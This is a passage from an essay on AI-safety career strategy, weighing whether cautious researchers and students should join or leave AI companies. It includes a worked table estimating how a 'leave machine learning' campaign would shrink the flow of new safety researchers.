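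The calls followed Coxon's resignation, but other pressures were already at work. OpenAI's chief scientist had publicly supported slowing down on the Sunday before the resignation, and Senator Sanders had announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September. Coxon probably made it easier for executives to say in public what some already thought. No company is known to have changed a specific plan because he left. When Anthropic postponed a training run in November, its leaders were under pressure from worried staff and worried outsiders, so supporters of either strategy can claim credit.

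The public record is also a biased sample. A researcher who persuades a company to run another month of tests usually can't tell anyone, whereas a resignation makes the news. On the other hand, companies have an incentive to publicise a model they held back, but not the warnings they overruled.

Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. An evaluator such as METR could ask safety staff in confidence how often they had recommended a delay or a change, and what the company did next. It could then look for cases where a team lost its most cautious members and check whether the company overruled warnings more often afterwards. People who take a job to gain influence could write down beforehand which decisions they hope to affect and what would make them leave. Carlsmith has done some of this, saying he would see strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he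 wanted. But a reader asked under what conditions Anthropic should drop out of the race, and without an answer to that question nobody can tell whether the time to leave has come.

### Employees and students

Leaving is different from never joining. An employee who quits loses access to unreleased models and internal discussions, and may lose a great deal of money, but keeps first-hand knowledge, which is why journalists wanted to hear from Coxon. A student has neither the access nor the knowledge, so few people would have noticed if a student had posted the same warning and announced they were going into another field.

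The case for joining is also weaker for most students than for Carlsmith. He arrived with about seven years of research experience, a public record of his opinions, and enough standing to negotiate what he could publish. A new graduate usually accepts the contract offered and works on whatever project needs doing. Promotion can come quickly in such fast-growing companies, and Zarkesh was leading a team within two years. But he was disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind.

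Timing also matters, because a student who starts a doctorate now would reach a company in about 2031. Benton thinks that AI agents smarter than any living person may arrive within the next couple of years. A student who expects that can't sensibly plan to join a company in 2031 and influence what it does during the dangerous period, but on that timeline, refusing to enter the field would also do almost nothing to slow AI. A student who expects slower progress has more reason to consider seeking influence, and more time to seek it first at a university, a government institute or an evaluator.

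Bengio's story is most useful to students, because they can look at the evidence before their reputation, friendships and mortgage depend on what they conclude. A student who joins an AI company would do well to choose a role in which caution is part of the job, and to tell a friend outside the company what would count as a reason to quit.

### What safety research would lose

Safety researchers learn to train models, run experiments and read results in the same departments as other AI researchers, often from the same supervisors. Korbak's doctorate, for example, was on using reinforcement learning to align language models, and he later applied those techniques at Anthropic. There are exceptions, such as Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy. But a department that closed its machine-learning doctorate would also stop training most kinds of safety researcher.

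A campaign that mainly reaches cautious people would do more damage than an even cut, because nearly all safety researchers come from that group. Suppose a quarter of the 200 cautious entrants in the earlier example go into safety research and everyone else goes into capabilities work. The table compares two messages the campaign could send to the cautious entrants. In the first, it asks them to leave machine learning, and half do. Employers hire average replacements, who choose their work in the same way as the original entrants. In the second, it asks only those heading for capabilities work to switch to safety. Half agree, and average newcomers fill their places in capabilities work.

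| | Safety researchers | Capabilities researchers | Cautious share of capabilities researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 50 | 950 | 16% |
| "Leave machine learning" | 30 | 970 | 9% |
| "Switch to safety research" | 125 | 950 | 9% |

The call to leave machine learning reduces the number of new people entering safety research by 40 per cent and slightly increases the number entering capabilities work, because most of the replacements choose capabilities. This assumes that employers fill every vacated place. If they filled none, capabilities work would lose 75 of its 950 entrants, about 8 per cent, and safety research would lose half of its 50.

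The second message removes just as many cautious people from capabilities teams, so redirecting them to safety research doesn't solve the selection problem, but it does add 75 safety researchers. They would need jobs, and there are currently more applicants than places. A campaigner who chose this message would therefore also have to raise money for posts at universities and independent institutes. Otherwise, many of the people who switched would end up applying to the safety teams of the companies they had meant to avoid.
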